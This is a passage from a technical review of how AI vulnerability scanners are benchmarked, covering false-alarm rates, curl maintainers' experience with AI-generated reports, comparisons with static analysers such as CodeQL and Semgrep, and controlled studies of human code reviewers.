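HoF-Bench measures recall but not false alarms. Every task contains a known bug, and nobody checked the findings that didn't match it. Some of these may be wrong, and some may be real flaws without a CVE. Others may describe a different CVE in the benchmark, because the judge compares each report only with its own task's bug. RealVuln, by contrast, includes safe code that looks dangerous, so that false alarms can be identified.

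The figure of 3.4 findings per CVE is also favourable to the models, because they read only files associated with a known bug. A search of the whole project would cover many other files, and any findings there would give the reviewer more to check without rediscovering a known bug.

The choice of bugs also favours the models. An AI system had already found every one of them, so the benchmark excludes any flaw that such systems cannot find. The 68% is an estimate of how often small models can repeat another AI system's discoveries when told which files to read, not of the share of all vulnerabilities they would find.

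Simecek and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They add that the CVEs are public, so they can't exclude contamination, and that no person has audited the judge, which comes from the same vendor as the highest-scoring model. All of them worked for or were affiliated with AISLE, which has an interest in showing that its discoveries are real and that its approach works with cheap models. But the company has released the data and run records, so outsiders can check the scoring.

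### Why rare bugs make false alarms expensive

A tool that rarely raises a false alarm on any one function can still produce mostly false alarms, because a project contains so many safe functions. Take an invented tool that catches 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones:

| | Balanced test | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 1,000 | 10 |
| Safe functions | 1,000 | 9,990 |
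| Bugs caught | 800 | 8 |
| False alarms | 10 | about 100 |
| Precision | 99% | 7% |

The tool performs equally well in both columns. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each report, the 108 reports from the project take 54 hours to review, or nearly seven hours for each real bug.

In general, let $r$ be the tool's recall, $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of safe functions that it flags) and $\pi$ the share of functions that are vulnerable. Then

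$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, precision depends mainly on how $f$ compares with $r\pi$. For half of the reports in this project to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%. Readers should also check whether a published "false positive" percentage is a share of the safe functions or a share of the tool's reports. Here the tool flags 1% of the safe functions, but 93% of its reports are wrong.

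Ding and colleagues designed a score for PrimeVul with this problem in mind. A detector trained on labelled functions usually gives each function a number, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a function counts as vulnerable. For the Vulnerability Detection Score, or VD-S, the threshold must keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.5%. The score is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector then misses:

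$$\text{VD-S} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \le 0.5\%.$$

A lower VD-S is better. PrimeVul's test set has 25,216 safe functions, so the cap allows 126 false alarms. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 had a VD-S of 89.6%, so it caught about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions. If it also raised all 126 false alarms, just over a third of its reports were correct. The other four open models missed between 89% and 92% of the vulnerable functions.

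VD-S can rank models differently from F1. On Big-Vul, StarCoder2 had a slightly higher F1 than another code model, CodeGen2.5 (68.3% against 67.3%). But under the cap on false alarms, StarCoder2 missed 69% of the vulnerable functions and CodeGen2.5 missed 62%, so a buyer who wanted few false alarms would have been better off with CodeGen2.5.

These detectors are old and weak by today's standards, but the reason for the cap still applies. Even 0.5% is a high rate for a large project. In the example above, it would allow about 50 false alarms. The score also requires a threshold that researchers can adjust. A chatbot that answers only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" has one fixed false-alarm rate, which may be far above the cap.

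### False-alarm rates of newer models

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) measured that rate for six frontier models. The researchers work for SuperIntel, which develops its own security models, and they tested one of these alongside the six. Each model judged 150 individual functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them vulnerable and 72 safe. A vulnerable function counted as found only if the model also named the exact type of weakness.

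| Model | Vulnerable functions found | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel's own model | 85% | 10% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% |

Dahiya and colleagues conclude that security needs specialised models like theirs, but the table is weak evidence for that. On 72 safe functions, their model raised 7 false alarms and Codex 5.3 raised 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

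The high rates for most of the frontier models are harder to dismiss. Codex 5.3 had a precision of 85% in this nearly balanced test. If it flagged 15% of safe functions in the invented project, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms and find eight real bugs. An actual search would probably produce better results, because a model can look up the surrounding code and doesn't have to judge every function. CORRECT's examples showed that a fixed function can look unsafe because the reader can't see the code it calls.

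### Three models, three lists

In November, the security company Echo published a comparison of three newer models searching real projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same search framework and the same versions of three widely used open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, and findings about documented behaviour or code that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues.

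An unknown number of the other 325 findings were duplicates, so they can't all be counted as false alarms. A person or program still has to spend time recognising the duplicates.

Only one of the 121 issues appeared on all three models' lists. Another 20 appeared on two lists, and the remaining 100 on only one. Echo takes this as evidence that the models look for different things. Some of the disagreement may instead be variation between runs of the same model. In HoF-Bench, 62% of the successes were bugs that a model found in some but not all of its four identical passes. To separate the two explanations, Echo would need to compare the overlap between two runs of the same model with the overlap between two different models.

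Either way, the small overlap makes it hard to calculate recall from such a search. If each new model adds dozens of issues that the others missed, the combined list is probably far from complete, and the total number of bugs is unknown.

The models also overrated the severity of what they found. They rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical, but automated tests confirmed only 31 at that level. They also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol treated one issue as documented behaviour, while Mythos put the same issue at High and GLM-5.3 put it at Critical. Echo's tests rated it Low. Echo hasn't named the projects because their developers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't yet check these results.

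### The reports that reached curl

Often only a handful of maintainers deal with such reports. In *Death by a thousand slops*, a July 2025 post on daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and that about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obviously AI-generated, although Stenberg suspected it in many cases.

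Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. At the low end, that is an hour and a half of work per report, or about 30 hours for every real vulnerability, since one report in twenty was genuine. Some reports took much longer, and *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) gives a range of hours to several days for an assessment.

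The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), almost every report involved AI, but the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15%, roughly the 2024 level. The number of reports had doubled compared with 2025. By late May, the project was receiving more than one a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

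Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. The team can close a false report once it has established that there is no flaw, but for a genuine one it also has to judge the severity, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. The maintainers' workload can therefore grow even as precision rises. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and since 26 October it has asked people to submit less serious ones in public, partly so that others can help assess them.

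### Bugs that are not vulnerabilities

In November, curl's maintainers assessed a batch of reports from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's models search open-source projects. The service had sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the result:

| curl's assessment | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

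The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct and 91% if any real bug does. The first figure measures whether the scanner can tell a security flaw from an ordinary bug, and the second comes closer to measuring whether it understood the code. Only one report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability also depends on the project's current requirements and documentation. curl had recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a year earlier it might have accepted some of the 36. In May, a scan with Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the team accepted one after several hours of review. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

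Anthropic's own figures look much better. According to Penligent, a security vendor, Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source projects. They judged 90.6% valid, and 62.4% kept their high or critical rating. These figures don't contradict curl's, because Anthropic's sample contained only findings that the model had rated serious, whereas 44 of the 45 in curl's batch were rated low. Curl's findings were also judged by its own maintainers, who know what its documentation promises and have to deal with the consequences of accepting a report.

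A single count of "false positives" combines different kinds of report. Dahiya and colleagues separate reports with no security relevance from those that describe intended behaviour, have no practical impact, are purely theoretical, result from the test setup or repeat another report. Most of these still take a reviewer's time, but only some show that a model misread the code.

### Reproducing a bug before reporting it

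A system can spare reviewers false alarms by reporting only the flaws it confirms by running the code. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to memory errors in C and C++. Inexpensive models read every file and propose possible flaws, and the system discards duplicates and ranks the rest. A stronger model then tries to write an input that triggers each of the most promising ones. The system reports a flaw only if the program fails when run on that input under a tool that detects memory errors.

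On 100 projects with known bugs, REVELIO found 175 vulnerabilities. Three general coding agents found 55, 39 and 31 at a similar cost. Hou and colleagues report no false positives for REVELIO and a substantial false-positive rate for the agents.

The reporting rule prevents false positives, so their absence doesn't show that the models' first guesses were accurate. The rule also excludes flaws such as Zip Slip, which cause no memory error, so this kind of test mainly measures whether a system can find and trigger memory errors. Maintainers may also decide that a reproducible failure is harmless.

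Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, applied the idea to a wider range of flaws, including path traversal and missing permission checks. Their system, which comes from the security company Knostic, searched eight projects with 64,132 functions. It kept the 2,281 functions that outside input could reach, and a model narrowed these to 586. The next steps reduced the list further:

- A model flagged 376 functions as potentially vulnerable.
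- A model playing the part of an attacker with realistic limits kept 190 findings.
- Automatically written tests reproduced 144 of them.

Korda and Evron call the 190 findings that passed the second step "confirmed", although no program had run yet. Reproduction is stronger evidence, but a language model wrote both the test and its environment, so a mistake in either could produce a false confirmation. Of the 46 findings that failed the last step, 24 had inconclusive results and 8 ended in an error, so some of those 32 may be real.

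### Repeated runs, reviewers' time and cost

Models give different answers from one run to the next, so a single run is a poor measure of what a tool can find. Simecek and colleagues therefore report the expected number of bugs found in $k$ passes. If a model made $n$ passes and found bug $j$ in $c_j$ of them, that number is

$$\text{success@}k = \sum_j \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_j}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

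A bug found in one of four passes adds 0.25 to the one-pass score, 0.5 to the two-pass score and 1 to the four-pass score. The result therefore doesn't depend on which pass came first.

Simecek and colleagues found that passes on the same bug resemble each other more than independent trials would, so the success rate of one pass isn't a safe basis for predicting the effect of more. If a model had an even chance of finding a bug on each pass, four independent passes would all miss it only 6% of the time, but repetition helps less than this calculation suggests. More passes also produce more reports, so a study that gives recall after four passes should count the reports from all four as well.

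Published costs are mostly for running the models. Divided by the number of results, they look very low:

| System | Cost of the models | Result | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoF-Bench, GPT-5.6 luna | $128 | 65 known CVEs rediscovered | $2 |
| Echo's three models | $355 | 121 potential issues | $3 |
| OpenAnt | $1,461 | 144 findings reproduced by a test | $10 |
| REVELIO, seven well-tested projects | about $300 | 19 previously unknown memory errors | $16 |

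The last column should not be used to rank the systems, because their tasks were so different. GPT-5.6 luna started with the relevant files already identified, while REVELIO had to find unknown bugs in projects that had undergone automated testing for five to eight years. Other systems have cost far more, up to $1,247.66 for one project in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a run of more than three days with a different model.

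The figures in the table exclude the pay of the people who read the reports. Li, Jiang and colleagues spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 warnings by hand, or at least 25 minutes per warning. At that rate, reading all 446 of Echo's original findings would take about 186 hours. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that would cost $9,300, or 26 times as much as running the three models. Automatic checks like Echo's can remove much of that work, but evaluators should report what the checks cost and how many real bugs the checks discarded.

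A useful figure for a buyer is therefore the total cost of the models, checks and reviewers, divided by the number of bugs that the maintainers accepted. Studies rarely have all of these numbers, partly because maintainers can take weeks to decide. Even a complete figure would be hard to apply to other software. OpenAnt spent $229 on the workflow program Flowise and reproduced 64 findings, less than $4 each, but it spent $443 on OpenSSL and reproduced one.

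## Comparison with static analysers

Programmers were searching code for vulnerabilities automatically long before language models existed, mostly with static analysers. A company that already has an analyser needs to know what a model would add. Researchers can compare a model's score with that of an analyser, which was never trained on write-ups of the bugs being tested.

### From user input to a dangerous call

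Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, used small JavaScript web applications as test code. One of them has a page that checks whether a server can be reached. In outline, it does this:

```
host = the "host" value in the visitor's request
run the system command "ping -c 1 " followed by host
```

The visitor is supposed to enter a server's name, but a command injection flaw lets them add text that the system will treat as another command.

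The simplest kind of rule matches code that looks dangerous, such as a call that runs a system command built by joining text to a variable. That rule would flag the second line, but it would also do so if `host` were always a fixed name chosen by the programmer, because it ignores where the value comes from.

Data-flow analysis tracks how values move through a program. A "taint" rule lists sources, where outside data enters the program, and sinks, operations that such data must not reach unchecked. It can also list functions that make the data safe. For example, the analyser can mark a value from a request as tainted, follow it through assignments and function calls, and report a flaw if it reaches a command without passing through one of the safe functions.

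Semgrep mostly matches patterns in the structure of source files. It also has taint rules, which *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes as limited to a single file. CodeQL first converts the program into a database that includes data-flow graphs (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026), and each rule is a query on that database. If the page passed `host` to a helper function in another file, CodeQL could follow it there, but single-file rules could not.

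Both tools depend on the lists in their rules. *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) reports that CodeQL's security rules typically name particular library functions as sources and sinks. If a library function runs commands but is missing from the list, the analyser may report nothing.

### No training data, but not neutral

A static analyser of this kind does not learn from text, so its results cannot come from training on the advisory for zt-zip. It also gives the same results each time it scans the same code. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that applies rules and then a language model. In ten scans of the same copy of Pillow, a Python image library, the rules produced the same 30,594 matches and the same 8,115 candidates for the model to check. The model's final findings differed from run to run.

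However, people write the rules, often after a famous bug. CodeQL's documentation describes the pattern that Snyk publicised in 2018 as Zip Slip. An analyser with a rule for that pattern has an advantage on the zt-zip bug, much as a model trained on the advisory does, but the analyser must still match its rule to the code.

The date of a rule set therefore matters much as a model's training cutoff does. Tang and colleagues found that CodeQL's December 2021 release lacked a use-after-free query that the 2024 release contains. If a test runs today's rules on a bug from 2022, the analyser benefits from several years of later rule development. Newer versions can also miss bugs that older ones detected. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment with 114 versions of CodeQL and 3,993 CVEs, in which 21 previously detected CVEs went undetected after a version change.

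Analysers can use shortcuts too. One CodeQL query looks for passwords and other secrets written to log files. *Beware of the Unexpected* notes that the query identifies these secrets partly by variable names that suggest sensitive data. Renaming the variable could hide the flaw from the query.

### What analysers miss

Tang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested static analysers on real CVEs. Lipp and colleagues (2022) found that individual analysers for C missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues (2023) found that seven Java analysers together missed 70.9% of the vulnerabilities they were tested on.

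These figures probably understate how useful analysers are. Many projects run them during development, and a bug fixed before release never gets a CVE. Collections of CVEs therefore contain relatively few of the bugs that analysers catch easily.

Tang and colleagues ran a much larger test in November, with 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They used three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer (an analyser that summarises what each function does) and one set-up of Semgrep. They counted a tool's result as "vulnerable" if it raised at least one qualifying warning in the files that the fix changed.

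The seven F1 scores ranged from 0.066 to 0.478, all below the 0.67 of a rule that always answers "vulnerable". When code versions were ranked by number of warnings, the AUC was between 0.495 and 0.526, so vulnerable versions received about as many warnings as fixed ones. Newer CodeQL releases had more than twice the F1 of the oldest, but their recall and false-alarm rate rose by similar amounts.

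For example, in HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, the 2024 release of CodeQL warned about a possible overflow on the same line before and after the fix for a CVE. The fix dealt with an empty header field and did not change that line. The warning was unrelated to the CVE, but it counted as a correct detection on the old version and a false alarm on the new one.

Analysers that flag both versions of a pair resemble the models that called both vulnerable, but the comparison is harsh on analysers because they report many kinds of problem and a fix usually removes only one. The results show that a warning somewhere in a file is a poor indicator of whether a particular CVE is present, but they do not show how often the tools found the actual bug.

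### RealVuln

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared static analysers with AI models on 26 small Python applications, about 20,000 lines in total, deliberately made vulnerable for teaching or hacking contests. Reviewers manually labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, meaning code that looks dangerous but is safe. In one trap, a login function passes the user's input to a database library. This resembles SQL injection, where input becomes part of a database command, but the library handles the input safely.

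There were three classes of scanner:

- Three rule-based analysers ran with their default settings.
- Ten general-purpose models worked as agents, all with the same prompt.
- Two systems were built for security work. One was Kolega.Dev, which Pellew and Raza develop, and the other was GitHub's SecLab Taskflow Agent, running GPT-5.4.

A report counted as correct if it named the right file, an accepted CWE type and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. If a scanner returned nothing for a project, all of that project's vulnerabilities counted as missed.

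| Scanner | Projects completed | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based** | | | | | | |
| Semgrep | 25 | 20.5% | 17.5% | 18.9 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | 25 | 28.2% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| SonarQube | 26 | 61.1% | 6.5% | 11.8 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| **General-purpose models** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 53.7 | 51.7 |
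| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 77.4% | 49.1% | 60.1 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 79.0% | 45.6% | 57.8 | 49.8 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 54.3 | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| GLM-5 | 22 | 75.3% | 43.9% | 55.5 | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 22 | 70.7% | 37.1% | 48.7 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 24 | 61.8% | 36.6% | 46.0 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 74.8% | 35.2% | 47.9 | 39.4 | 37.2 |
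| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 24 | 92.7% | 26.3% | 41.0 | 30.7 | 28.4 |
| Grok 3 | 21 | 83.7% | 19.7% | 31.9 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| **Security-specialised** | | | | | | |
| Kolega.Dev | 26 | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 66.5 | 73.0 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | 26 | 60.5% | 7.7% | 13.7 | 9.3 | 8.4 |

F2 and F3 are versions of F1 that give recall more weight. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the general formula is

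$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

F3 sets $\beta$ to 3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Pellew and Raza chose it as their main metric because a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time.

That choice puts their own product, Kolega.Dev, first. It leads on F2 and F3 but comes sixth on F1, behind five general-purpose models. Based on the precision and recall in the table, it overtakes Sonnet 4.6 once recall has about 1.7 times the weight of precision. Those figures also imply about 860 false alarms for Kolega.Dev and about 90 for Sonnet. Kolega.Dev found some 210 more vulnerabilities, so it raised nearly four additional false alarms for each additional vulnerability. Some buyers would accept that ratio, but F3 barely penalises it. A scanner that found every vulnerability and raised four false alarms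 for each one would have an F3 of 71, almost the same as Kolega.Dev's.

Pellew and Raza say that specialised scanners beat general-purpose models, and general-purpose models beat analysers, under all three metrics. Their table supports only the second claim. The SecLab agent, a specialised scanner, scored below the analysers Semgrep and Snyk Code on every metric because it examines only three to five threat categories per project.

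The models outperform the analysers whichever metric is used. Sonnet's scores imply that it made about 430 reports, 337 of them correct, while Semgrep's imply about 580, 118 of them correct. A reviewer using Sonnet would have read fewer reports and found nearly three times as many bugs.

The models' lead over the analysers would probably be smaller elsewhere, for several reasons. The analysers ran with default settings. Rule-based tools found 32% of the SQL injection flaws and general-purpose models found 95%, which is surprising because taint rules exist largely to find such flows. Tuned rules might have found more. An analyser may also have reported the line of the database call when the label was on the line where the input arrives, and it earned no credit if the two were more than ten lines apart. Pellew and Raza also labelled a missing login check as a vulnerability, even where the teaching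 application left it out by design, and a missing check gives a taint rule no dangerous call to look for.

The applications are public and have probably been in training data for years. Some of the labels came from published walkthroughs. Pellew and Raza argue that the traps reduce the problem of memorisation, because remembering that a file is vulnerable doesn't help a model avoid flagging safe code in the same file. But a model that remembers a walkthrough knows which flaws are real, so it could avoid the traps too. Pellew and Raza also point out that people wrote these applications before AI-generated code was common, but that doesn't affect whether a model has memorised them.

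Finally, RealVuln has about one vulnerability for every 30 lines of code. Precision would be far lower in ordinary software, where nearly all code is safe. The company Semgrep found much lower precision in an older test of coding agents on web applications, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*. Only 2 of Claude Code's 38 reports of SQL injection were correct, compared with 13 of its 59 reports of flaws that let one user open another user's records. Semgrep attributes the poor SQL injection result to difficulty following data across files and functions. It sells an analyser that competes with these agents, but its explanation is consistent with the models' better results on RealVuln's small applications.

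### Semgrep on kernel bugs

Zibaeirad and Vieira also ran Semgrep on CWE-Trace, the collection of Linux kernel bugs used earlier to compare old and new CVEs. Its recall was 0.3% on bugs from 2024 or earlier, which is about one bug in 314, and zero on the 103 bugs from 2025. Its precision of 33.3% on the older bugs suggests that it raised only about three alarms. Its accuracy was still about 50% because it labelled nearly everything safe.

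A general rule set was unlikely to find many of the bugs in CWE-Trace. Such rules describe mistakes that recur in many programs, such as passing a null pointer to a library function. The largest group of bugs in CWE-Trace, 43% of the older ones and 60% of the newer ones, concerns when the kernel creates, shares and releases resources, and finding these usually requires knowing the kernel's own conventions. For example, the faulty line in the use-after-free bug described earlier set a field to true, which no general rule forbids. Zibaeirad and Vieira also supplied extracted blocks of code, so a taint rule might find neither the source nor the sink.

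The conclusion that pattern matching cannot recover the causes of these bugs is too broad for a test of one tool with an unnamed rule set. Someone who knows the kernel could write a rule for a particular convention, and it might find every violation.

The result also depends heavily on the set-up. In Tang and colleagues' test, Semgrep searched whole files with 170 rules for C and C++ and had the highest F1 of the seven set-ups, but one generic rule produced 63% of its qualifying findings. Semgrep can therefore appear to find almost no C vulnerabilities or a large share of them, and neither figure is good evidence of how many it recognised.

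### Two analysers on Rust bugs

The Rust benchmark *RUSTMIZAN* consists of code that compiles, so it can also test analysers that need a complete program. Its appendix demonstrates this with two such analysers, each tested on a single known bug. Each found its bug in the whole package, the reduced file and the reduced function.

Kani tries to prove that a program has certain properties, or to find an input that violates them. It found an out-of-bounds write in the package `sized-chunks` and no longer reported it after the fix. But a person must first write a short piece of code that specifies what to check. The two lines written for this test called the vulnerable function directly, so Kani didn't have to locate it.

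Without such help, RAPx reported that a function in the package `chttp` released the same memory twice, with a stated confidence of 50%. After the fix, the warning disappeared for normal execution but remained for cleanup after an earlier step fails. A yes-or-no score would count the remaining warning as a false alarm, even though it is more specific and may be correct.

These results show that an analyser can distinguish a bug from its fix when its method models the relevant behaviour. The file-level warning counts for C and C++ did not show this. Each tool was tested on only one bug, so the results cannot be used to estimate detection rates.

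### Repeatability

In June, Tal and colleagues, who work for Snyk, tested whether models report the same flaws when they scan the same code repeatedly. Their reference was the 44 flaws that Snyk Code, the company's analyser, had reported in ten small JavaScript projects. Snyk Code and five configurations of Claude each scanned every project five times, for a total of 300 runs.

Snyk Code scored 100% every time, but only because its own findings were the answer key. The informative part is how often the models repeated themselves:

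| Claude model and effort setting | Reference findings matched | …in all five runs | Other findings | …in only one run | …in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

Overall, 85% of the matched findings appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the unmatched ones. Part of this gap comes from how findings were counted. A model matched a reference finding if it named the same type of flaw anywhere in the project, whereas two unmatched findings counted as the same only if their type, file and line all agreed. A model that described one unmatched flaw but gave a slightly different line number each time would appear to have found several flaws.

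Models can report the same finding in every run and still be wrong. In one project, a function with a database-like name only printed its input and returned an empty list. The models reported SQL injection there in all 25 runs, while Snyk Code correctly reported nothing. In another project, the models reported a probably real SQL injection in all 25 runs. Snyk Code never reported it, and the scoring counted the finding against the models.

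Tal and colleagues also found that models tended to report one instance of a repeated flaw and leave out the rest. In the largest project, Opus 4.6 at high effort missed every path traversal in the reference findings. A static analyser applies its rule to every matching line, so it should be better at finding all the instances. However, the code in the published example deletes a file using a name stored in the database, and whether an attacker could control that name depends on how the application chose it. No independent reviewer had checked the reference findings, so some of the missed flaws may be harmless.

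### Joining a model to an analyser

Models can supply knowledge that rule sets lack, and analysers can trace data consistently. IRIS, a 2024 system, combined the two by having a model decide which library functions in a project are sources and sinks, then using CodeQL to trace data between them. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of 120 Java vulnerabilities, compared with 27 for CodeQL alone, and that IRIS raised fewer false alarms.

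The model only labels functions, so it cannot earn credit just by answering "vulnerable". It could still recall from an advisory which function matters. The comparison is also between CodeQL's general rules and rules adapted to each project, so a person who adapted the rules by hand might achieve part of the gain.

Later systems give the model more of the work:

- *QLPro* (2025) has models write new rules. With two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it found 41 known Java bugs, compared with 24 for CodeQL's official rules. It also reported six previously unknown ones.
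- *QLCoder* (2025) writes a complete CodeQL query from the record of a known CVE and succeeded for 53.4% of the CVEs. It did well on path traversal (31 of 48) but failed on both CVEs in the category for missing authorisation.
- *ARQ* (2026), from August, improves existing C and C++ queries by testing them on small programs that an agent writes and runs. It targets memory and pointer errors that lists of sources and sinks do not directly capture.

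*QLCoder* starts from the CVE record, which supplies much of the answer. Such a system shows that a model can turn a description of a flaw into a working rule. This requires some understanding of code but is easier than discovering the flaw. The *CheckerBench* benchmark (October 2026) tests this skill with 300 tasks, 147 of which involve CVEs published in 2024 or later.

A combined system also has the limits of both its parts. In *The History Is the Detector*, repeated runs recovered some bugs that the model had wrongly rejected, but none that the rules had never passed on. Snyk (2026) plans to compare models alone, analysers alone and the two together.

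### Conditions for a fair comparison

The model and the analyser should receive the same code, each in a form it can use. A model can comment on a fragment, but many analysers need a project that compiles. Analysis may also fail during a run that finishes. Semgrep reported parsing problems or timeouts in 79% of Tang and colleagues' cases, yet every run was marked as successful. If an analyser skips a file and the researcher records "no warning", a technical failure is scored as a judgement that the code is safe.

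The types of bug should also match. GitHub states that the default security queries in CodeQL 2.24.3 cover 166 CWE types, and that an extended set adds 35 more. A miss on any other type shows only that nobody had written a rule for it. A study can report recall both for the covered types, which describes how well the rules work, and for all types, which is what a buyer would get.

Researchers who write a careful prompt for the model should also choose and adjust the analyser's rules, using bugs that are not in the test. The rules should be older than the test bugs, for the same reason that researchers prefer bugs from after a model's training cutoff.

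Equal review effort means comparing the tools at the same number of reports or the same number of hours of review. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) ran 124 queries on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects. A set of rules this broad can produce many reports per project. A model that returned only five reports per project might look much better on precision and worse on recall. If a person or a second model filters one tool's reports before scoring, the other tool's reports need the same filter.

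The standard for a match has varied widely:

| Test | What counted as finding a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Pellew and Raza | An accepted type, in the right file, within ten lines |
| Tal and colleagues | The same type anywhere in the project |
| Tang and colleagues | Any qualifying warning in a file that the fix changed |

A report of path traversal in the right file but 40 lines from the flaw would earn credit in the last two tests but count as a false alarm in the first. None of the three tests requires a correct explanation. An analyser that reports a data flow shows the route from source to sink, so a researcher can check whether the fix closed that route. A researcher can check a model's explanation in the same way if it names the same steps.

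## Comparison with human auditors

Another yardstick for a model is a person who reviews code for security. Historical vulnerabilities are a poor basis for this comparison, because a collection of CVEs contains only bugs that somebody found. Take an invented program with 100 vulnerabilities, of which people have found and recorded 20. A model finds 30, including 10 of the recorded ones:

| | People | Model |
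|---|---|---|
| Share of the 20 recorded vulnerabilities | 100% | 50% |
| Share of all 100 vulnerabilities | 20% | 30% |

A test built from the CVEs would give only the first row. People score 100% in that row because the answer key contains only vulnerabilities that people found, so the 20 that only the model found don't count. Nobody can fill in the second row for real software, because the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown.

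Records of failed reviews don't show how often reviewers catch security defects. Researchers studying Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, collected 516 code reviews that had caught a security defect and 374 that had let one through. They assembled the two groups to compare them, and the second group includes only defects that somebody noticed later, so the counts don't mean that reviewers catch 58% of security defects.

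Researchers have to know about the bugs beforehand to calculate a detection rate, so they plant flaws in the code or use a small program they have already checked.

### Reviewers in controlled experiments

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program. The researchers wrote the code themselves, so no participant would know it already. The change was about 140 lines long and dealt with employees' holidays. It contained one ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities, which the researchers assigned at random:

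- In the SQL injection version, the program puts an employee's ID straight into a database command.
- In the unchecked-quantity version, employees can buy extra days off, but the program doesn't reject a negative number of days. It would then credit the employee with money instead of charging for the days.

The participants believed the study was about code review in general. Most were working software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

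| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the vulnerability | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found the ordinary bug | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |

The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity, but its counts give 21%. It also describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the odds ratio. The detection rate was only about three times as high.

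The two groups did about equally well on the ordinary bug, so a difference in effort is unlikely to explain the gap. Textbooks and even cartoons have made SQL injection a familiar pattern. The other flaw looks like harmless multiplication, and to find it, a reviewer has to imagine an input that no honest user would enter. People find familiar patterns much more easily than flaws whose consequences they have to work out. If a model does too, that alone doesn't distinguish it from a human reviewer.

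After the first review, the researchers told all 146 participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let them look again. By the end of the second review, 86 (59%) had found their vulnerability, up from 66 (45%) after the first. The higher figure is fairer to compare with a model's score, because most tests tell the model to look for vulnerabilities.

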